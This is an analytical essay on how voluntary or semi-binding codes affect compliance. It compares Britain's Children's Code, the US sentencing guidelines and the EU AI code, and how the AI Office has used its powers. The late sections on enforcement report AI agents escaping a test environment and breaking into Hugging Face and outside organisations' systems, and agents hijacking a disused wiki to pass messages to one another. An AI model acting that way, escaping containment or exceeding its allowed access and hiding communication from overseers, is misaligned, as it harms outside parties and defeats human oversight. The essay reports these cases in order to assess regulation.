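The four companies made 42 changes in 2021, more than in any other year. Of these, 25 were to default settings, which the code specifically covers, compared with 12 in the previous four years combined. The companies announced 21 of the 25 in the summer or early autumn, around the end of the transition. In July, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for everyone under 16, and for everyone under 18 in some countries. Snap's changes peaked in 2023, unlike those of the other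 three companies.

### Other explanations for the 2021 peak

None of the announcements mentioned the Children's Code. Wood found only five references to any legislation, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to the EU's audiovisual media directive. He inferred the code's influence from the timing and content of the changes. Companies may avoid crediting a law for fear of encouraging more legislation, so their silence is weak evidence against the code's influence. Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why, but only eight replied, and they gave little information.

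The timing makes some other laws unlikely causes of the peak. The EU's GDPR had applied since May 2018. The DSA became law in 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023, so neither had a final text when Instagram changed its default in July 2021. Companies sometimes act early to influence a law still under discussion, but the deadline for the Children's Code was only weeks away.

After 2021 the effects of the three laws are much harder to separate. Meta restricted the targeting of advertisements at under-18s in 2021, in line with the code's standard on profiling. By 2023 all four companies had stopped using profiling to target advertisements at children, a practice the DSA prohibits. Wood accepts that some changes probably resulted from several laws together.

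Pressure from other regulators is a stronger rival explanation, even for 2021. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an inquiry in September 2020 that covered Instagram's practice of making children's accounts public by default. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* against TikTok mentions a 2021 Dutch fine over how the company explained its use of data to users, including children, and a 2019 American settlement over children's data. Bad publicity could also have contributed. Newspapers reported Facebook's leaked internal research on teenagers in mid-September 2021, too late to explain what Instagram did in July, but campaigners and American politicians had been criticising the platforms for much longer.

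The study has no comparison group that could show whether the code caused the changes. Ideally, a researcher would compare the same service in Britain and in a country without such a code, but companies often did not disclose where a change applied. Wood recommends that they do so. Even with that information, the comparison might understate the code's effect, because a company that changes its product worldwide to satisfy one regulator also changes it in the comparison country.

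The count also depends on what companies chose to publicise. Wood's team heard about major changes that nobody had announced, and a company that expects scrutiny might issue more press releases without making more changes. *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024) separately attributes 91 changes on six platforms to the code, but it also relies on public announcements.

Wood is a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, and the centre that published his study is a joint initiative of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. These ties are a reason to check his attributions carefully, though the dates of the announcements are public. The code probably caused a good number of the default changes, because they were concentrated just before the deadline, but the timing is not enough to estimate how many.

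The companies did much less about checking users' ages. The code requires a service either to establish its users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or to give every user the protections meant for children. Wood found only four announcements about age checks in the whole period. He cites an estimate that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to American users under 18. Companies still earn advertising money from a private account, but an effective age check may remove a young user altogether. The potential loss of revenue may explain why the companies were quicker to change their settings.

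### What happened after the first changes

Wood repeated the study for 2024 to 2026 and recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. Tools such as parental controls had overtaken default settings as the most common type of change on the four original companies' services, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026). Only five companies answered requests for information this time, and several large platforms said they lacked the resources to respond, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives*.

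This could mean that the code's influence was fading, because a parental control protects a child only if a parent finds it and switches it on. Less worryingly, the companies could have already changed their most important defaults. Posos Devrani (2026) combines the two explanations in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, arguing that the companies had built their defaults and then turned to measures that are easier to announce and harder to verify. Counting new changes cannot show which explanation is right, since a company that has finished the work and one that has lost interest would both record few new defaults.

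Posos Devrani partly blames the safe harbour in section 49 of the Online Safety Act, which she thinks encourages companies to treat a code as the most they need to do. The timing gives this only limited support, because the study period began in 2024 and Ofcom's codes on protecting children did not take effect until July 2025. There may have been other causes.

Platforms can make more changes without making children safer. Of the 70 platforms, 46 used some method of estimating or verifying age. But in a survey that Posos Devrani cites, about a third of children said they had bypassed an age check, and more than a quarter of parents said they had let their child do so. The number of new safeguards would also be a poor measure of how safe an AI developer's models had become.

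### Fines under data protection law

The ICO has imposed three notable fines over children's data, and all of them rested on the UK GDPR.

| Company | Fine | What the ICO found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | £12.7 million, 2023 | Use of under-13s' data without parental consent; unclear information for users | TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026 |
| MediaLab, owner of the image site Imgur | £247,590, February 2026 | No lawful basis for using under-13s' data; no assessment of the risks to children | Imgur had already restricted access in the UK |
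| Reddit | £14.47 million, February 2026 | The same two failings | Reddit appealed in April 2026 |

The TikTok case is not evidence of the code's force either way, because the conduct in question ended in July 2020, before the code began. TikTok argued that the law's protection for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary purposes covered its use of the data. It lost on that point in August 2026 (MLex, *TikTok loses preliminary appeal over £12.7m UK child-privacy fine*, 2026) and agreed to pay the £12.7m fine the following month (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026).

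In *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children’s Code*, the 5Rights Foundation called the MediaLab penalty the first fine under the code. This description is loose because section 127 does not make anyone liable merely for departing from the code. The ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026) likewise lists only UK GDPR articles, on lawful processing, children's consent and impact assessments.

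The code still influenced the Reddit case. Addleshaw Goddard explains that in 2021 the ICO looked for high-risk services that appeared not to conform to the code, and opened the investigation after finding that Reddit had no age checks. When the ICO later decided that Reddit should have assessed the risks to children, it cited the code alongside the UK GDPR. *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (ICO, 2026) lists the factors the ICO considered in setting the amount: the number of children, the potential harm, the duration and Reddit's turnover. The code is not on that list. The AI Office could likewise use the AI code to choose whom to investigate.

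The large platforms changed their default settings in 2021, more than four years before the MediaLab and Reddit fines. If the code caused those changes, it was because the companies expected enforcement, feared bad publicity or wanted to settle what the law required of them. Those motives were not enough for Reddit, which introduced age checks only in July 2025. The ICO sent Reddit its provisional findings that month, and Ofcom's codes on protecting children also took effect then, so it is unclear which prompted the change.

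Imgur instead withdrew from the UK. The ICO notified the site's owner, MediaLab, on 10 September 2025 that it intended to impose a fine, and Imgur was unavailable in the UK by the end of the month. The ICO's *Statement* (2025) called this the company's own commercial decision. AI developers can also leave a market, and a study that counts only new safeguards would miss that response.

Parliament has since put part of the code's subject matter into binding law. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends the UK GDPR so that online services must take account of children's need for greater protection when they design their products. DLA Piper expects that following the code will help companies comply. Researchers will therefore find it harder to separate the code's effect from the statute's.

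### Britain's planned code on AI and automated decisions

Britain is also preparing a statutory code for AI. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to write a code on the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The ICO (2026) included work on the code in its plans for 2026/27, published at the end of May.

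The code was still unfinished in August, when the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) that it expected the code to have the same weight as the Children's Code. The regulations themselves place no new duties on businesses. An independent panel has to consider the code, except for any parts on national security, before it goes to Parliament.

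Once the code is in force, a developer that trains models on British users' personal data would have a semi-binding code to consider in Britain as well as in the EU. The British code would cover data protection, so it would have little bearing on many of the dangers in the AI code's Safety and Security chapter, such as help with biological weapons. But it could provide a better test than the Children's Code did if researchers record what developers do with personal data before the code takes effect, including in countries where it will not apply.

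### Sentencing guidelines that stopped being binding

The American sentencing guidelines are a rare case in which the same rules existed both with and without binding force. Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984, partly because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The Commission's guidelines took effect in 1987. Under them, the judge assigns the offence one of 43 levels of seriousness and the defendant one of six categories of criminal history, which together determine a range in months, such as 30 to 37. Until 2005, judges had to stay within the range unless the case had some feature the Commission had not adequately considered.

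The Supreme Court ended this system in *United States v Booker* (2005). The guidelines allowed a sentence of at most 21 years and 10 months for Freddie Booker, based on what a jury had found about his crack cocaine. The judge then found that Booker had probably dealt in a much larger quantity, which raised the range to between 30 years and life, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because binding rules had increased the sentence based on facts that no jury had found. It therefore struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but may choose a sentence outside it.

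The Sentencing Commission publishes the share of sentences that fall within the range. Its fiscal years run from October to September.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Sentences within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2001 and 2002 | Binding | About 65% |
| October 2003 to June 2004 | Binding, with stricter appeals | About 72% |
| Fiscal year 2006 | Advisory | About 62% |
| Fiscal year 2014 | Advisory | 46% |
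| Fiscal years 2021 to 2023 | Advisory | A little over 40% |

The share fell by about 10 percentage points soon after *Booker* and by roughly another 20 over the next 15 years or more. Judges therefore mostly kept to the range at first, even though they no longer had to, and moved away from it gradually.

### How *Gall* treats a departure

In *Gall v United States* (2007), the Supreme Court explained how strong a judge's reasons must be for sentencing outside the guideline range. Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy while at university, but left after about seven months, stopped using drugs, finished his degree and built up a business. He later admitted what he had done and pleaded guilty. The range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeal court overturned the sentence because it thought such a large departure required extraordinary circumstances.

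The Supreme Court restored the probation by seven votes to two. It held that appeal courts may not demand extraordinary circumstances to justify a sentence outside the range, or apply a formula based on its distance from the range. They may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, but not that one outside it is unreasonable. A judge must still first calculate the range correctly, then consider the other factors in the statute and explain the sentence, with stronger reasons for a large departure than for a small one. If the judge has done this, an appeal court cannot overturn the sentence merely because it would have chosen a different one.

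Lord Bingham's test in *Munjaz* similarly combines careful reasons with respect for the decision-maker. The AI Act does not require the Commission to show an AI provider that respect.

### What the sentencing figures can rule out

*Booker* took effect on a single day, with no new edition of the guidelines and the same judges, so a sudden change in the types of crime or defendant is unlikely to explain the initial fall. The choice of starting point is a more serious problem. In 2003 Congress told appeal courts to review departures more strictly and the Commission to make them rarer, which helped to push the share of sentences within the guideline range up to 72%. Measured from 2002, the fall after *Booker* was only about three percentage points. The loss of binding force may therefore have had a small initial effect, and the rest of the fall may have reversed the effect of the 2003 law.

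Prosecutors also affect the figures by asking for sentences below the range, often because the defendant helped them with another case. In fiscal year 2006, about a quarter of all sentences were below the range with the government's support, and only about 12% were below it without that support. The share of sentences within the range therefore understates how often judges followed the guidelines when prosecutors had not supported a lower sentence.

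Other causes matter more for the later decline. In 2014 the Commission voted to lower the ranges for drug offences, and many judges applied the lower ranges before they took effect. Those sentences counted as departures from the old ranges. During the pandemic, immigration cases fell from about 40% of the total to about 30%. Judges sentence those cases within the range more often than most, so the overall share of sentences within the range would have dropped even if no judge had sentenced any differently.

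In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), the legal scholar and economist Crystal Yang used data on more than 600,000 defendants to compare judges in the same courthouse. Cases there are assigned at random, so each judge should receive a similar mix over time, and a lasting difference between their sentences probably comes from the judges. Yang found that these differences doubled after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Judges appointed after the ruling also seemed less attached to the guidelines than judges who had worked under them when they were binding, which helps explain why adherence kept falling for years.

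A judge gains no money or competitive advantage by sentencing outside the guideline range, and loses none by following it. An AI developer that hires outside evaluators has to pay them and may have to delay a launch, so it has a stronger motive to depart from a code that nobody can enforce directly. But the Commission can fine a developer whose alternative breaches the AI Act, while nobody can fine a judge for an unreasonable sentence. Because of these differences, the American percentages cannot be used to forecast compliance with the AI code. The gradual decline is more relevant, because a forecast based on the first year after *Booker* would have greatly overestimated how closely judges would follow the guidelines a decade later. High compliance in the AI code's first years could be equally misleading, especially if developers come to expect that the AI Office will accept most departures.

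## How AI developers have behaved under the AI code

The AI code is about 17 months old, so it is too early to see a slow decline like the one in American sentencing. The Commission also could not fine anyone over general-purpose models until August 2026. But some large companies refused to sign the code and still had to meet the duties in the AI Act, so comparing them with the signatories gives some idea of how much difference signing makes.

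### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The page gives no reason for the shorter list, but the large companies Kroet named are still on it.

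In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's formal approval of the code. The adequacy assessment therefore mattered to at least one large developer before anyone had tested its legal effect.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission notes that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the company has said it did not sign the code and that it honours copyright opt-outs directly. The claim that it did not sign is true only of the transparency and copyright chapters.

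Meta is not on the list. Nor are the main Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent.

### Meta's refusal and the replies to it

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). City AM's *Meta* reported that he also predicted the code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them.

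According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, the EU's position was that companies that did not sign the code might face more scrutiny, but this does not answer Kaplan's objections.

His complaint about scope has some basis. For example, Article 53 does not include the code's 14-day deadline for answering downstream companies. But missing that deadline is not in itself a breach of the Act. Refusing to sign also does not remove the legal uncertainty, because Meta then has no agreed list of measures to cite as evidence of compliance.

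There is little sign so far that the code has kept the most capable models out of Europe. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series among the models released in the EU between August and early December 2025. All three companies had signed the code. Their releases are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Kaplan's prediction, though they do not rule out delays or abandoned products.

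### Training-data summaries before the power to fine

The AI Act requires both signatories and other developers to publish a summary of their training content, so these summaries allow the most direct comparison between the two groups. The AI Office published a six-page template on 24 July 2025, and the requirement applied to models released from 2 August.

Most leading developers did not publish a summary in the first several months. OpenAI and Google described their training data only very briefly in the documents that accompanied their new models, as Open Future complained in December 2025.

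The following month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched systematically for public summaries of training content for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller organisations. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, resembled the template but did not claim to be the required summary. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

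Blankvoort and colleagues then graded the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the provider had given its contact details or named its datasets. They scored each point as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave more weight to the important ones. They reported the results as percentages for transparency, meaning how clearly and fully the provider answered, and for usefulness to people who might want to exercise their rights.

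The Swiss AI Initiative, which has not signed the code, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft, which has signed it, scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Small organisations completed the template within six months, so it is hard to believe that the largest companies could not, even with more data to describe and more lawsuits to worry about. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, offers a simpler explanation: companies were probably exploiting the year in which the Commission could not enforce the duty.

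### The rush of summaries in the summer of 2026

The large developers began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. Kieran Maynard, who maintains a dataset of the summaries, wrote in July 2026 that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published at least one, while Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. Meta, which had rejected the code, had published a summary before two companies that had signed all of it.

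xAI published its first summary later that month. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) was last updated on 29 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July, three days before the Commission's powers took effect.

The research group behind the January audit counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 7 August 2026). By early December it had found 80, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. In the meantime, developers had released new models and Microsoft had published summaries for several old ones, so the rise overstates the improvement. Even so, the change around the deadline was large, as it was when many new default settings appeared just before the Children's Code took full effect.

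Chinese developers followed the same pattern without signing anything. In August the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries.

The summaries were mediocre. In August the lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template includes a question about which websites the provider crawled, but no provider had listed them. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so a rightsholder could not tell which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which left it unclear whether it had used them.

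Signing the code does not seem to have produced better summaries. In December, Meta's three summaries each had a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same as seven of Anthropic's eight. OpenAI's had a C+ and a D+. Maynard found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI had ticked "yes" for every category of data source, while Google had answered only three of the six questions. The best grades went to small organisations that train on open data, such as Pleias, a signatory, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which has not signed.

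The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but do not have one. All come from full signatories, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic. But the lab calls its analysis preliminary, and the list is evidently incomplete. It contains no model from Alibaba, for instance, although the lab has found no summary from that company either. Some of the 46 may also be variants of models that already have summaries, so they might not need their own. The list still shows that signing the code does not guarantee compliance with a clear statutory duty.

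### Safety frameworks

Signatories send their model reports and serious incident reports to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot count the incidents or judge how candidly developers described them. Outsiders can, however, examine the safety frameworks that companies have published for managing severe risks.

These frameworks began before the code. Companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul promised to write them, and at least 12 had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks. More than half of the announcements came in 2025.

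*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some are similar to provisions in the AI code. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

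Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

The six companies that had signed the whole code averaged 22%, and the five that had signed none of it averaged 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the entire gap, since the other four full signatories also averaged 16%. Meta's 21% was slightly better than Google DeepMind's 20%. Other assessments rank Google well above Meta because they include safety research and documents about particular models, whereas Stelling and colleagues considered only the commitments in each company's framework.

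Many of the commitments were too vague to enforce. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", and they described unacceptable risk with undefined words such as "severe". Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Signatories also write their own frameworks under the code, so the AI Office may receive equally vague commitments unless it insists on more specific ones.

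A company may also fail to keep a clear commitment. xAI, which signed only the code's safety chapter, had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattack skills, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them.

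Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to how new the frameworks are, scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues did their study. By signing the code, it has since agreed to give one to the AI Office, so the regulator may have a document that no other outsider has seen.

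### What signatories disclose about their models

Two studies have compared how much signatories and other developers disclose about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed across 100 kinds of information, including the energy used in training, the results of safety tests and the rules for users. The average score was 41 points. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher than the rest, with xAI counted as a signatory.

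Much of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. Without IBM, the signatories' lead would fall to about four points. Yet the AI Accountability Lab has not found a training-data summary for any of IBM's recent Granite models.

The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the code made signatories more open. The companies or the researchers compiled the information in May and June 2025, before the Commission published the final text, although companies could respond to their scores until September. Signatories were therefore already more open when they signed. Wan and colleagues believed that the code had not affected how much companies disclosed, though they saw signs that it had influenced the content of the disclosures. This conclusion is more credible because Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the code's authors and had more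 reason than most to look for an effect.

*MÖVE* (2026), a later benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found an even smaller gap. It gave the 18 models from signatories an average score of 27.6 and the 21 others 26.3. Nearly all the difference came from information on how customers may use a model. Companies that sell access to their models need usage policies for commercial reasons, while many of the non-signatories were research groups that gave their models away. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs.

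### OpenAI's account of its own compliance

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement on how it had responded to the AI Act. The statement described the code as a shared framework for transparency, safety and security. It cited OpenAI's pre-release tests, its use of outside experts, the reports it publishes with major models, and its policy on serious risks, the Preparedness Framework.

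Much of what AI developers do under the code began before it. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023, and it stressed that it had tested models extensively "for years". A company that already did much of what the code recommends can sign without changing much, so its compliance is weak evidence of the code's influence.

OpenAI's main new document is the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's safety and security practices align with legal requirements, including the code, according to its customer help page *EU AI Act*. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a similar Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. These documents show that legal requirements at least led both companies to describe their practices in a form that a regulator can check, but not that either company changed those practices.

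OpenAI's public statement resembles the general explanations in British annual reports more than the specific ones. It does not identify any measure in the code that OpenAI has not taken, or any practice that OpenAI introduced because of the code. It also omits the Copyright chapter, the part most relevant to the company's disputes with publishers and musicians. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller account, but outsiders cannot use the public statement to check whether the company has kept its commitments.

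### Promises without a statute behind them

American developers had made similar promises before, with no statute behind them. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to accept eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to have their models tested by outsiders, protect the models from theft and report their limitations. The White House set no penalties and assigned no one to monitor compliance.

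Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did well where disclosure helped them commercially, and all 16 reported what their models could do. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant only that a company had published no adequate evidence, so some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

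Publicity has since had some effect, even without a legal duty. According to Wan and colleagues, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed by December 2025 how they protected their main model from theft. Some did so only because the researchers had asked. The two studies cover different companies, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

Five months after the AI Act began requiring summaries of training data, none of the six leading developers had published one. Compliance with the White House commitments was initially better overall, but many of those commitments were easy to keep, whereas a detailed account of training data can help a claimant in a copyright case. A fairer comparison is with the White House commitment on protection against theft, a subject companies were also reluctant to discuss and on which most of them scored zero. The AI Act's binding duty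 did not overcome that kind of reluctance until the power to enforce it was close.

### Other explanations for good behaviour

The table compares Meta with seven companies that signed at least part of the code. The scores come from the four audits already described. The grades are listed with transparency first and usefulness second.

| Company | Chapters signed | White House commitments, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 | Training-data summaries, December 2026 |
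|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All | 83% | 33% | 35 | C+, D+ |
| Anthropic | All | 80% | 34% | 46 | C to C+, D+ |
| Google | All | 77% | 20% | 41 | C+, C |
| Microsoft | All | 73% | 18% | Not scored | D to C+, F to C |
| Amazon | All | 67% | 18% | 39 | C+, C+ |
| Mistral | All | Not a party | None published | Under 20 | C, C |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Not a party | 16% | 14 | C to C+, C |
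| Meta | None | 67% | 21% | About 30 | C, D+ |

Meta, which did not sign the code, ranks below most of the full signatories in the transparency index, but it was already behind four of them on the White House commitments in 2024. Its safety framework and summaries are about as good as theirs. If signing had substantially changed companies' public conduct, Meta should have fallen further behind by the end of 2026.

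The similarity does not prove that the code has no force, because the AI Act also applies to Meta. Meta may even have used the code as a guide to what the Commission expects. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office spent the first year supporting implementation and discussing technical compliance with providers. Those discussions could have influenced both signatories and non-signatories.

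American state laws have also influenced how developers behave. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The AI code requires signatories only to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so a published framework is better evidence of California's influence than of the code's. New York has also passed a law on the most advanced developers.

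California also has a statute on training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that the first disclosures under it, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were broad descriptions that stayed close to the statute's wording. Both companies later gave the EU similarly general answers. They seem to decide how much to reveal mainly by what a law clearly requires, whether or not they have signed a code.

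The hardest problem in judging the code's effect is that many of the practices it calls for are older than the code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from Oxford, collected passages from more than a dozen companies' existing documents that were relevant to individual measures in the third draft of the Safety and Security chapter. The drafters had based much of the chapter on what leading developers already said they did, so high compliance with those measures would be expected even if the code had no force.

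The code's influence would be easier to detect in a measure that few companies had taken before July 2025 and that no other law requires. If signatories then adopted such a measure and Meta did not, the code would be a likely cause. Only the AI Office can make that comparison for most of the Safety and Security chapter, because it receives the model reports. The office began sending formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

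## How the AI Office has used its powers since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 24 August. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate from requesting documents to taking a model off the market. The table shows which powers the Office had publicly used by 5 December.

| Power | Article of the AI Act | Publicly known use |
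|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Requests to more than 30 companies in August; questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |
| Evaluate a model, with access to it | 92 | None |
| Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model | 93 | None |
| Make a provider's commitments binding | 93 | None |
| Fine a provider | 101 | None |

The Commission had also not announced any finding that a provider had broken the Act. It may have gone further in private, since it seldom names the companies it contacts. Before August, OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to a new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A spokesperson said at the time that the Commission would obtain access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began. It had not announced doing so.

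### The first formal requests

Two incidents became public shortly before the powers took effect. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, and an official said the Commission would see whether to "follow up more formally", according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

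The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Companies whose models have systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions two days later in a Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

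The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) applies the figure of 30 to all the requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

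The Office's question about outside evaluators probably came from the code. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators. A recital of the Act mentions independent testing as one option, but the code calls for it in much more detail.

Mätzler writes that the Office expected providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". A provider that has not signed must comply with the Act but does not have to follow the chapters. If Mätzler's phrase reflects the Office's approach, the Office is using the code as a checklist for all providers, including those that have not signed.

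### An incident report that the Act may not have required

In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki. OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A spokesperson said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about a company's planned measures, but would not say when OpenAI had filed this one. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

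Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a disused wiki hardly amount to serious harm to property. Hennis thinks the code made it easier for OpenAI to report anyway. In the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The chapter also calls for them to consider near misses, which the Act does not mention.

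The code may have led OpenAI to do more than the Act requires. But Hennis infers OpenAI's motive from the wording of the code, and another motive is plausible. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before they said anything publicly, so the company had good reason to show that it was cooperating.

### Questions about the break-ins

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over that summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information.

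It is unclear whether these requests were new. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, points out that she did not name the companies. The August requests covered the same subjects, so Euronews may have been describing the same letters.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

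The code already covers part of this. Hennis explains that a signatory must reassess its whole risk framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. If the break-ins met that description, OpenAI and Anthropic should have been ready to explain in detail what they had changed. A vague answer would suggest that they had not kept the commitment and give the Office a reason to look more closely at their compliance with Article 55.

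### Whether signing the code made a difference

The Commission's guidelines promised signatories more trust and warned other providers to expect more requests. Virkkunen, however, said the August round left out some developers because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. Signing may still have helped indirectly, because signatories meet the Commission in a taskforce on the code. At one meeting they discussed how to forecast risks and identify harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

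The AI Office based its copyright requests on what companies had done. A company that had not published a training-data summary could expect the same letter whether it had signed the code or rejected it. This was reasonable because the summary is compulsory in both cases.

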